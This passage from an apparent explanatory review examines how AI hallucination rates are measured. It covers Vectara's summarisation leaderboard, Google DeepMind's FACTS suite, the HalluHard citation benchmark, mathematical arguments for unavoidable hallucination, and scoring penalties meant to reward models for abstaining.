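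Vectara changed the prompt at the same time, telling models not to infer anything and to keep each summary within 20% of the original length. This might have affected the rates, but it cannot explain why, within the new test, complex documents produced more hallucinations than simple ones and rates generally rose with document length.

Some of the increase with length may occur because longer summaries have more room for errors. Summaries in the old test were mostly 60 to 120 words long, while the new limit allows summaries of the longest documents to run to thousands of words. If 1.5% of 80-word summaries contain a hallucination, about 7% of 400-word summaries would contain one at the same rate per word.

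### DeepSeek-R1 and the habit of adding facts

Vectara's results added to the suspicion that reasoning models hallucinate more. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported a rate of 14.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 3.9% for the non-reasoning V3. A follow-up post, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, listed three more pairs in which the reasoning model hallucinated more, though the difference was small between OpenAI's o1 (2.4%) and GPT-4o (1.5%).

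Later entries on the same leaderboard did not follow this pattern. GPT-5 had a lower rate at its high reasoning setting (1.4%) than at its minimal one (4.9%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with and without thinking. DeepSeek's updated versions of R1 and V3 scored 7.7% and 8.0%, so the gap between them had disappeared, partly because V3 had got worse.

Vectara also tested whether R1's chain of thought caused its hallucinations. When V3 wrote summaries from R1's reasoning, V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. These results suggest that the cause is how R1 writes its final answer, which may result from its training.

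Vectara's explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding facts it treats as relevant. For example, one article said only that a comedian and a rapper host the show *Weekly Idol*. R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the article. Vectara calls such an addition benign, meaning that general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.

To check the explanation, Vectara had five people review both models' summaries of 50 articles for which the classifier had flagged only one of the two summaries.

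| Summaries out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign hallucinations | 33 | 7 |
| Other hallucinations | 13 | 12 |
| No hallucination | 4 | 31 |

R1 and V3 had almost the same number of harmful hallucinations. The sample is small, but it comes from the articles on which the classifier gave the two models different verdicts, and only those articles contribute to the gap on the leaderboard. Most of the difference between R1's rate of 14.3% and V3's 3.9% therefore seems to come from added statements that are true but not in the article.

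This would also explain why other graders found a much smaller gap. When Vectara had pairs of language models judge the same summaries, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4% and V3's between 2.0% and 3.0%. Those judges rated o1 slightly better than GPT-4o, the reverse of the classifier's ranking. In a separate check, Vectara found that a language model with a simple prompt missed most of R1's benign additions.

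### Whether a true addition is a hallucination

"South Korean" is accurate. The case for counting it as an error is that the prompt limited R1 to the passage, and that readers can't tell which statements came from the document. Another article described plants that police had found in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that police had discovered a cannabis grow house. Vectara confirmed that the plants were cannabis, but R1 had added that detail, and its summary attributes it to the police. Additions like these will sometimes be plausible but false.

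Whether a true fact from outside the document should count as an error depends on what the summary is for. A lawyer summarising a contract or a doctor summarising a patient's record needs to know what the document says, so any outside fact is an error. Someone reading about a television show is probably better off with the extra detail. A single rate doesn't suit both uses, so it would be more useful to publish benign and harmful additions separately.

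Researchers do not agree on whether benign additions to a summary count as hallucinations. FaithBench, a set of 750 human-labelled summaries of articles from Vectara's leaderboard, originally grouped summaries containing such additions with faithful ones when scoring detectors. Tamber and colleagues left them out as ambiguous, and the leaderboard's classifier often flags them as hallucinations.

### The classifier's own errors

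Tamber and colleagues found that an open version of Vectara's classifier averaged about 66% balanced accuracy on four sets of human-labelled summaries, and that the best language-model judge they tried averaged 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a detector catches and the share of sound ones it accepts, so random guessing gives 50%. Vectara says that the leaderboard uses a commercial version of the classifier, which may be better.

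As with OpenAI's grader for GPT-5, a low measured rate limits how many false alarms there can be, but not how many errors were missed. The classifier flagged only 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries. If its balanced accuracy on those articles was also 66%, it missed about two-thirds of the real hallucinations. Gemini's true rate could then be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to about 2.2%, if none was.

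Human labels also suggest that the old rates were too low. FaithBench covers summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, of 75 leaderboard articles on which detectors often disagreed. People found unwanted hallucinations, which exclude benign ones, in 396 of the 750 summaries. Even if the ten models had made no errors on the other articles, their average rate over the leaderboard's 1,000 documents would have been about 4%. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had official rates below 2%, though they may have been better than the average of the ten.

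The classifier's errors also vary between models. In the check of R1 and V3, it agreed with people on 88% of R1's summaries but only 70% of V3's. These figures imply that it flagged at most 10 of V3's 50 summaries, while people found hallucinations in 19. It may therefore have exaggerated the gap between the two models even under the strict definition. On the new documents, differences of a few percentage points between models could likewise reflect writing style. However, false alarms that affected all models equally could not explain rates above 10%, because one model scored 3.3%.

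Tamber and colleagues propose a better judge, FaithJudge, which shows a language model how people labelled other summaries of the same article. FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench. It still wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound summaries (13%), and it works only for articles that people have already annotated.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells software to detect and correct hallucinations, and recommends it at the end of its post on the new test. One of its own models ranked fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard. Its chief executive, Amr Awadallah, told the New York Times that AI models "will always hallucinate" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources*, 2025). This commercial interest does not make the figures wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat the new test without the private documents.

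### Google DeepMind's FACTS suite

In December 2025, Google's AI laboratory released a broader set of tests, described in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). It has four parts:

- **Grounding** asks for long answers based only on a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens.
- **Search** gives every model the same web search tool and asks questions that often need several steps, such as finding the sum of three boxers' birth years.
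- **Closed-book** asks trivia questions that five open models had all failed to answer.
- **Images** asks questions about pictures. An answer must include the essential facts and contradict none. One description of a mural failed because it gave the wrong colour for the artist's signature.

The table shows the percentage of answers graded accurate for six of the 15 models that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested in *The FACTS Leaderboard*.

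| Model | Grounding | Search | Closed-book | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 49.4 |

The shortfall from 100% includes unanswered questions, omissions and answers that don't address the request, so it is not a hallucination rate. No model averaged above 70%, which gave VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* its headline. But the image questions lowered the average a lot, and without them Gemini 3 Pro would average 76%.

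Google DeepMind emphasised that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on the search questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a figure that counts unanswered questions as errors. Wrong answers alone fell from about 24% to 12% of all questions.

However, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than its predecessor on grounding, which means keeping to a document it has been given. The margins of error, about 2 points on each result, can't easily explain the drop. Its hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's new documents also suggests a weakness in this kind of task, although it was much better than its predecessor at finding and recalling facts.

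The judges may be lowering the grounding scores. Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall result, rejected about 17% of the grounded responses and accepted about half of the ungrounded ones. GPT-5, a close second, caught more of the ungrounded responses but rejected 27% of the grounded ones. Used alone, these judges would give a flawless model scores of about 83% and 73%, so the best real score of 74% might be close to the highest the grading allows. A year earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had reported a top score of 83.6% on the same prompts with different judges.

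By March 2026, the top scores had each risen only about two points since December. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first on grounding with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro first on search with 85.6% and on closed-book questions with 78.9%.

Models can do much better on a narrower task with a clear right answer. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026) tested whether models made up evidence when asked for figures that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, answered all 204 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. A perfect score on 204 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. Noticing that a figure is missing is also easier than writing a long summary in which the document supports every detail.

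## HalluHard: web search in long conversations

Summarising tests give the model the right document, but a chatbot answering an open question has to find its own sources, often over several rounds of conversation. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on such conversations about law, medicine, academic research and programming. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, then checked whether the sources existed and supported the claims. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30%, compared with 60% for the same model without search.

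### Questions and checks

The benchmark has 950 starting questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, and the rest resemble past California bar exam questions. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with over 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. It wrote the medical questions from published treatment guidelines. The coding questions cover Python and three less common languages. One coding question is a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping a cluster of computers in sync.

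Another language model plays the user. It writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far, and the tested model answers with the whole history in its context. Each conversation has a starting question and two follow-ups.

Checking every claim would have been expensive, so Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions in each of law, research and medicine and sampled five claims from each answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. A model grader based on GPT-5-mini then checks each claim in three steps:

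1. It searches the web for the cited source, up to five times.
2. It downloads the full text, including PDFs, and picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
3. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Older graders often read only search-engine snippets, so they can miss a supporting sentence deep inside a paper. Statements that the model presents as uncertain do not count as hallucinations, nor do claims whose source the grader cannot open for technical reasons.

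Coding answers seldom cite sources, so the grader instead looks for instructions to install nonexistent software, imports of nonexistent packages, and calls to invented functions. For example, code that calls `pandas.read_jsonl` fails because the pandas library has no such function. A single problem fails the whole answer. The benchmark's average therefore combines claim-level rates from the other three fields with a response-level rate from coding.

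Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 research claims by hand. The grader agreed with them on 97% of decisions about whether the source existed and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93% of the decisions about support. In law, another person agreed with the grader on 86 of 100 such decisions. If all 14 disagreements ran in the same direction, a measured rate of 33% could be as low as 19% or as high as 47% by that person's standards. But the published examples include mistakes in both directions, which would partly cancel out.

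### Results with and without search

Fan and colleagues tested two models both ways. The table shows their hallucination rates.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
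| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a hallucination rate of about 30% with search for both models. That is accurate for Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2's rate was 38%.

Search lowered both average hallucination rates considerably, but the benefit varied by field. It cut Opus 4.5's rates in research and medicine by about two-thirds and halved GPT-5.2's rate in coding. GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus 4.5's rate in coding were slightly higher with search than without. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but search brought no clear benefit in either case.

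In law, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did. At its high reasoning setting without search, its hallucination rate was 25.7%, lower than either model's rate with search at default settings. Its rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting and 33.5% at the medium one, so more reasoning did not always help. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting tested. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes also had almost the same average, about 76%. Fan and colleagues note that when models reason more, they tend to write longer answers with more citations, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

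Among models tested without search, stronger ones generally hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all with little or no reasoning, and to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Newer entries without search reportedly include GPT-5.4-Thinking at 46.8% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 74.8%. If so, GLM-5.2 improved on GLM-4.7 by only about 2 percentage points, less than GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, which joined the leaderboard in July 2026, reportedly have rates of 50.9% and 59.7%. These two figures can't show whether search helped or hurt either model, because that requires testing the same model with and without search.

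The original results with search cover only OpenAI and Anthropic models. The grader could not open the links that Google's search service returned, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search. They also left out open models, whose standard interfaces had no built-in search. The 30% figure is therefore the better result of two search-enabled systems from late 2025, and other systems available then may have hallucinated less.

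### Invented sources and unsupported claims

A claim can fail because its source does not exist or because a real source does not support it. HalluHard gives an example of the second kind, in which a model generates the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper by Wei and colleagues. The citation is correct, but under the paper's criteria, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

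The first column of figures in the table below comes from Fan and colleagues, who published separate figures for the two failures on research questions. The other two columns are calculated by subtracting the first from the total hallucination rate, which leaves the claims that failed only because the source did not support them.

| Model | Source failed the check | Real source, unsupported claim | Unsupported, as a share of claims with a real source |
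|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | about 47% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | about 46% | about 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | about 45% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | about 23% | about 24% |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. It reduced unsupported claims much less, especially for GPT-5.2. Almost all of the drop in GPT-5.2's total rate came from fewer bad citations, and nearly half of its claims still cited a real source that did not support them. With search, GPT-5.2 described the sources it cited somewhat more accurately (last column), but it also cited many more real sources, so the number it misdescribed hardly changed.

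One reason is that finding a paper is easier than reading it. A paper's title and authors appear on many web pages, while the details of an experiment may appear only in the paper. According to Fan and colleagues, the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model can therefore find a relevant paper but has to guess its contents beyond the abstract.

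Opus 4.5 may also have had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.2 partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, rather than because it read them more carefully. It cited far more encyclopedic sources, which are ordinary web pages that a model can read in full, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. For a scientist who needs the original paper, the advantage of Opus 4.5 would be smaller than the measured gap.

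Some of the citations that failed refer to real sources. The grading instructions for the legal questions require every detail in a citation to match a real record, including the year, the court and the page. A real case with one wrong detail fails, and so does a citation too vague to identify a single source. The instructions for the research questions are similar. In one disputed example, the grader rejected a journal article because the model had given its last page as 644 instead of 645, but a person checking the same citation accepted it. The 28% and 39% rates without search are therefore upper estimates of how often the models made up a source, provided the grader reliably recognises nonexistent sources.

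HalluHard's grader, unlike the Stanford researchers, cannot see which documents a model's search returned. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that found the wrong page from one that misread the right page, although Fan and colleagues say a failed search should not count as hallucination.

### Mistakes carried into later answers

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer is based on the full history. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references from the first answer to a research question reappeared later.

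| Model, without search | Incorrect references | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Repeating an incorrect reference is a problem because a user may take the second mention as confirmation of the first. Some of the better models do this more often. GPT-5.2 had far fewer incorrect references than GPT-5 but repeated about twice as many of them.

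Still, most incorrect references did not reappear, so copying them can explain only part of the rise in rates. Errors might also spread in ways this count misses, such as when a model makes a false statement and then finds new citations for claims that follow from it. The later questions may also be harder. The model playing the user has instructions to write specific follow-ups, and in law to focus on precedents and principles, so a conversation may move from a general rule to a detail that few sources cover.

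The coding results, where rates fell in later turns, make this second explanation more plausible. Fan and colleagues found that coding conversations usually begin with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for fabrication. If the content of the questions can lower the rate in coding, it can also raise it in law. A direct test would put the same follow-up question to a model twice, once after its own flawed answers and once after corrected ones. Without that comparison, the rise is a reason to check later answers more closely, but it is unclear how much of it comes from earlier mistakes.

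### Why the rates are so much higher than in ordinary chat

In OpenAI's tests on representative ChatGPT conversations with browsing, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims contained an error. On HalluHard, with search, the rate was between 36% and 53% in law, research and medicine. Companies' own figures can also change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and then, the same afternoon, as 2%. A revision of that size would not explain the more than fortyfold gap between OpenAI's result for GPT-5.2 Thinking and the HalluHard rates.

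Much of the gap comes from which claims the testers check. An ordinary answer contains many statements of common knowledge, which keep the error rate low. HalluHard's grader checks only claims that cite a source and say something specific about what it contains. One of HalluHard's research questions asks how survival analysis, a standard set of statistical methods, deals with incomplete observations. A good model can probably explain this correctly from memory, but naming a paper that makes each point is much harder.

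A claim can therefore be true and still count as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% on HalluHard does not mean that 30% of the model's claims are false. The grader also fails a claim if the source supports only part of it. In one example, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should respond to struggling students with questions instead of solutions, and added a few sample questions for a physics class. The grader found that the book supported the general idea but failed the claim because the sample questions were not in the book. OpenAI's grader checks for factual errors, so it would probably have passed this claim.

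The subjects are difficult too. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models tended to decline questions about invented items but guess about real, obscure ones, such as a painting shown at a small gallery. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen just enough about the obscure item for the question to seem answerable. If so, tests built on invented things, such as *PhantomBench*, may miss the situation in which models are most likely to hallucinate. The coding results fit this idea, since most models made the fewest errors in Python, by far the most widely used of the four languages.

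HalluHard is closer to the work of a lawyer or researcher who needs exact citations than a test on everyday chat is. But its high hallucination rates would not apply to someone asking for a recipe or a simple explanation.

### Whether results without search matter

The AI researcher Florian Brand argues that only the results with search matter. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the benchmark's creators, replies that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, cannot run a search for every statement they make.

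Brand's position makes sense for HalluHard's task. Hardly anyone can recall the page numbers of a court decision, and a user who wants exact citations can usually turn search on. The test without search also lets the grader use the web while the model cannot. This setup produces hallucination rates of 75% to 84% on research questions, which are a poor guide to how a sensibly configured product would perform.

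Andriushchenko's reply is stronger for other kinds of work. An agent that writes a program or a long report makes hundreds of small factual assumptions and has to decide which to look up. It will get some wrong without suspecting it, and the hallucination rate without search is a better guide to those errors. Cost is a weaker objection to searching. Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents in search fees to check ten answers, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim, but that excludes the cost of the model that reads the results. An agent would also have to wait for each search.

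The results support publishing rates both with and without search. Opus 4.5 had a higher average hallucination rate than GPT-5.2-thinking without search and a lower one with it, so neither ranking predicts the other. One model's rate without search also should not be compared with another's rate with search. For example, GPT-5.4-Thinking's reported 46.8% without search should be compared with Opus 4.5's 60% without search, not with the 30.2% that Opus 4.5 achieved months earlier with search.

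## Does mathematics set a minimum hallucination rate?

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, to 30%. Three main mathematical results seem to rule out a rate of zero for any language model, however well trained. Their proofs are sound, but two apply only to models that closely imitate their training text, and the third does not show how often a model fails on questions that people ask.

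### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Birthdays are also arbitrary, but the answer to a sum is not.

The proof applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. For example, statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million should each make up, on average, about a millionth of real text. Pretraining moves a model towards calibration because it adjusts the model to match its training text.

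Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of cases seen exactly once to estimate the share of future cases that will be new. Here, about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. To match real text, a calibrated model must make about 20% of its own birthday statements about such people. It can't tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so almost all of these statements will be false, and the model will hallucinate on just under 20% of its birthday statements.

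Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration. In the birthday example, *s* is 20%, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, so a perfectly calibrated model (*δ* = 0) must hallucinate at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve a rate of about 20%, so no proof could raise the minimum much.

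The original bound is much weaker for birthdays. Its simplest form subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays, this amount is 300/364, or 82%, which leaves no minimum. The bound is more useful for facts with a vast number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an extra assumption about probabilities, the bound also gives no minimum once the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

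In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested how hallucination depends on single-appearance facts and calibration. The size of each effect varied considerably with the model and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying risky kinds of fact than for predicting a model's hallucination rate.

The bound sets no minimum rate for many of the errors that testers find, including fake citations and unfaithful summaries. Kalai and Vempala expect most published works to appear several times in the training text, because authors and institutions publicise them, so their bound does not require a model to invent references. Nor does it require a model to misreport a document in its prompt, since the system could check the answer against the document and discard a wrong one.

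### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

The second proof, from the same 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, also covers errors on facts that are not arbitrary. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of recognising one. The recognition test consists half of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half of random plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we label a statement "valid" whenever the model's probability of generating it is above 1/*E*, where *E* is now the total number of plausible errors. Then

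error rate ≥ 2 × *m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, *m* is the share of test statements it mislabels, and *V* is the number of valid statements. *δ* again measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates the statements it labels valid and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

For example, suppose the model gives each of the 365 possible dates for one unknown birthday an equal chance. Each probability is 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half of the test, so *m* is 1/2. Since *V*/*E* is 1/364 and *δ* is 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

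Now suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. The model gives this answer 100% of the time and the training text never does, so *δ* is 1. The right-hand side falls below zero, so the formula no longer requires any errors. The model therefore avoids the bound by imitating its training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues accept this and describe a simple system that would never hallucinate. It answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

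Such a system would make a poor chatbot, but a useful model can escape the bound in the same way. Training after pretraining already makes models less calibrated. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which both papers reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues add that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

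The recognition bound also covers errors that occur because a model is badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. One reason is that language models process text in chunks instead of letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. This kind of minimum applies only to a particular type of model, and a better type can have a lower minimum.

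### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes a formal world in which each question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates in this world if it still gets at least one question wrong no matter how much it is trained. The paper makes no assumption about calibration.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century. We list every model at every stage of its training, and every possible question. We then choose the correct answers so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on. The table shows this for three models and questions with two possible answers.

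| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **A** | B | A |
| Model 2 | B | **B** | A |
| Model 3 | A | A | **B** |
| Correct answer | B | A | A |

Each correct answer is the opposite of the answer in bold above it, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The same method works for an infinite list of models. Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger version, in which the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so each model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

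The weakness of this argument is that we chose the correct answers to contradict the models. Real facts, such as the capital of France, do not depend on what any model answers. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but we only need models to be right in ours. Xu and colleagues reply that the formal world is part of the real one, because people can ask a model to compute things. That is true, but it shows only that any given model will get some questions wrong, and they may be questions nobody would ask.

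One practical example from Xu and colleagues is listing every string of *n* characters that uses only two letters. There are 2^*n* of these, over a trillion when *n* is 40, and no existing model could write them all out in a reasonable time. But a model could reply that the list is too long instead of giving a wrong one, and few people would call an unfinished list a hallucination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability. These include nearly all the errors that testers measure, such as wrong birth dates and misdescribed court rulings.

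A model can make infinitely many errors and still err very rarely. If it erred only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, it would make infinitely many errors but only six in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger form of the theorem, in which every model errs infinitely often when judged against the same set of acceptable answers, but still reaches the conclusion in its title. Users care about how likely they are to ask a question that a model gets wrong, and diagonalisation does not provide that probability.

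*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) interprets the same mathematics more pessimistically, concluding that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because the number of errors is infinite. That does not follow without an estimate of how often people ask the questions that lead to these errors.

The computability argument treats abstention differently from the other two. In its formal world, "I don't know" is a wrong answer unless it is the correct output. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Such a refusal does fail the task, but it is not a false statement, so it would not count as a hallucination under the usual definition. Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also write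 that their most general theorem does not apply to a model that can consult outside sources, because it then learns about the correct answers in a way the proof does not allow for.

### Why models keep guessing

No theorem forces a finished model to guess. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute guessing largely to grading on accuracy alone, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses a birthday under this grading has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring and loses nothing if it is wrong.

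In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and final models, so the tests can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on them directly. Training reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer creates the same incentive. Search does not remove this incentive, because a model can still gain by guessing when its search finds nothing.

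This argument about incentives is plausible, but it does not measure how much hallucination they cause. The AA-Omniscience results show that some developers have trained models to decline far more often, even though most tests still reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects to score

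*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, we set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
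| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right raises a model's expected score. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline to answer.

The American SAT used to penalise wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exam does so or has done so. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to add such penalties to the most popular tests for language models and state them in the questions, instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests that developers can ignore. Stating the penalty also means that test-makers don't have to agree on how bad an error is. A model should guess only when the instructions allow it.

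### Tests of stated penalties

In the 2026 version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models with SimpleQA. They also tested a simple mitigation in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. The table shows average scores per question. For the last two columns, the instructions described the penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining.

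| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with double-check | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated | Penalty of 1, stated, with double-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The double-check lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every score when there was a stated penalty. Telling the models about the penalty also helped on its own, especially for Grok 4, whose score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

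The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the double-check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. The formula implies that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. They were either overconfident or did not apply the rule properly.

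Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations in much smaller open models. The main test covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The rule requires models to abstain more as the threshold rises, but when it rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the abstention rate barely changed with the instruction (−0.8 percentage points) and fell by 5.5 points without it.

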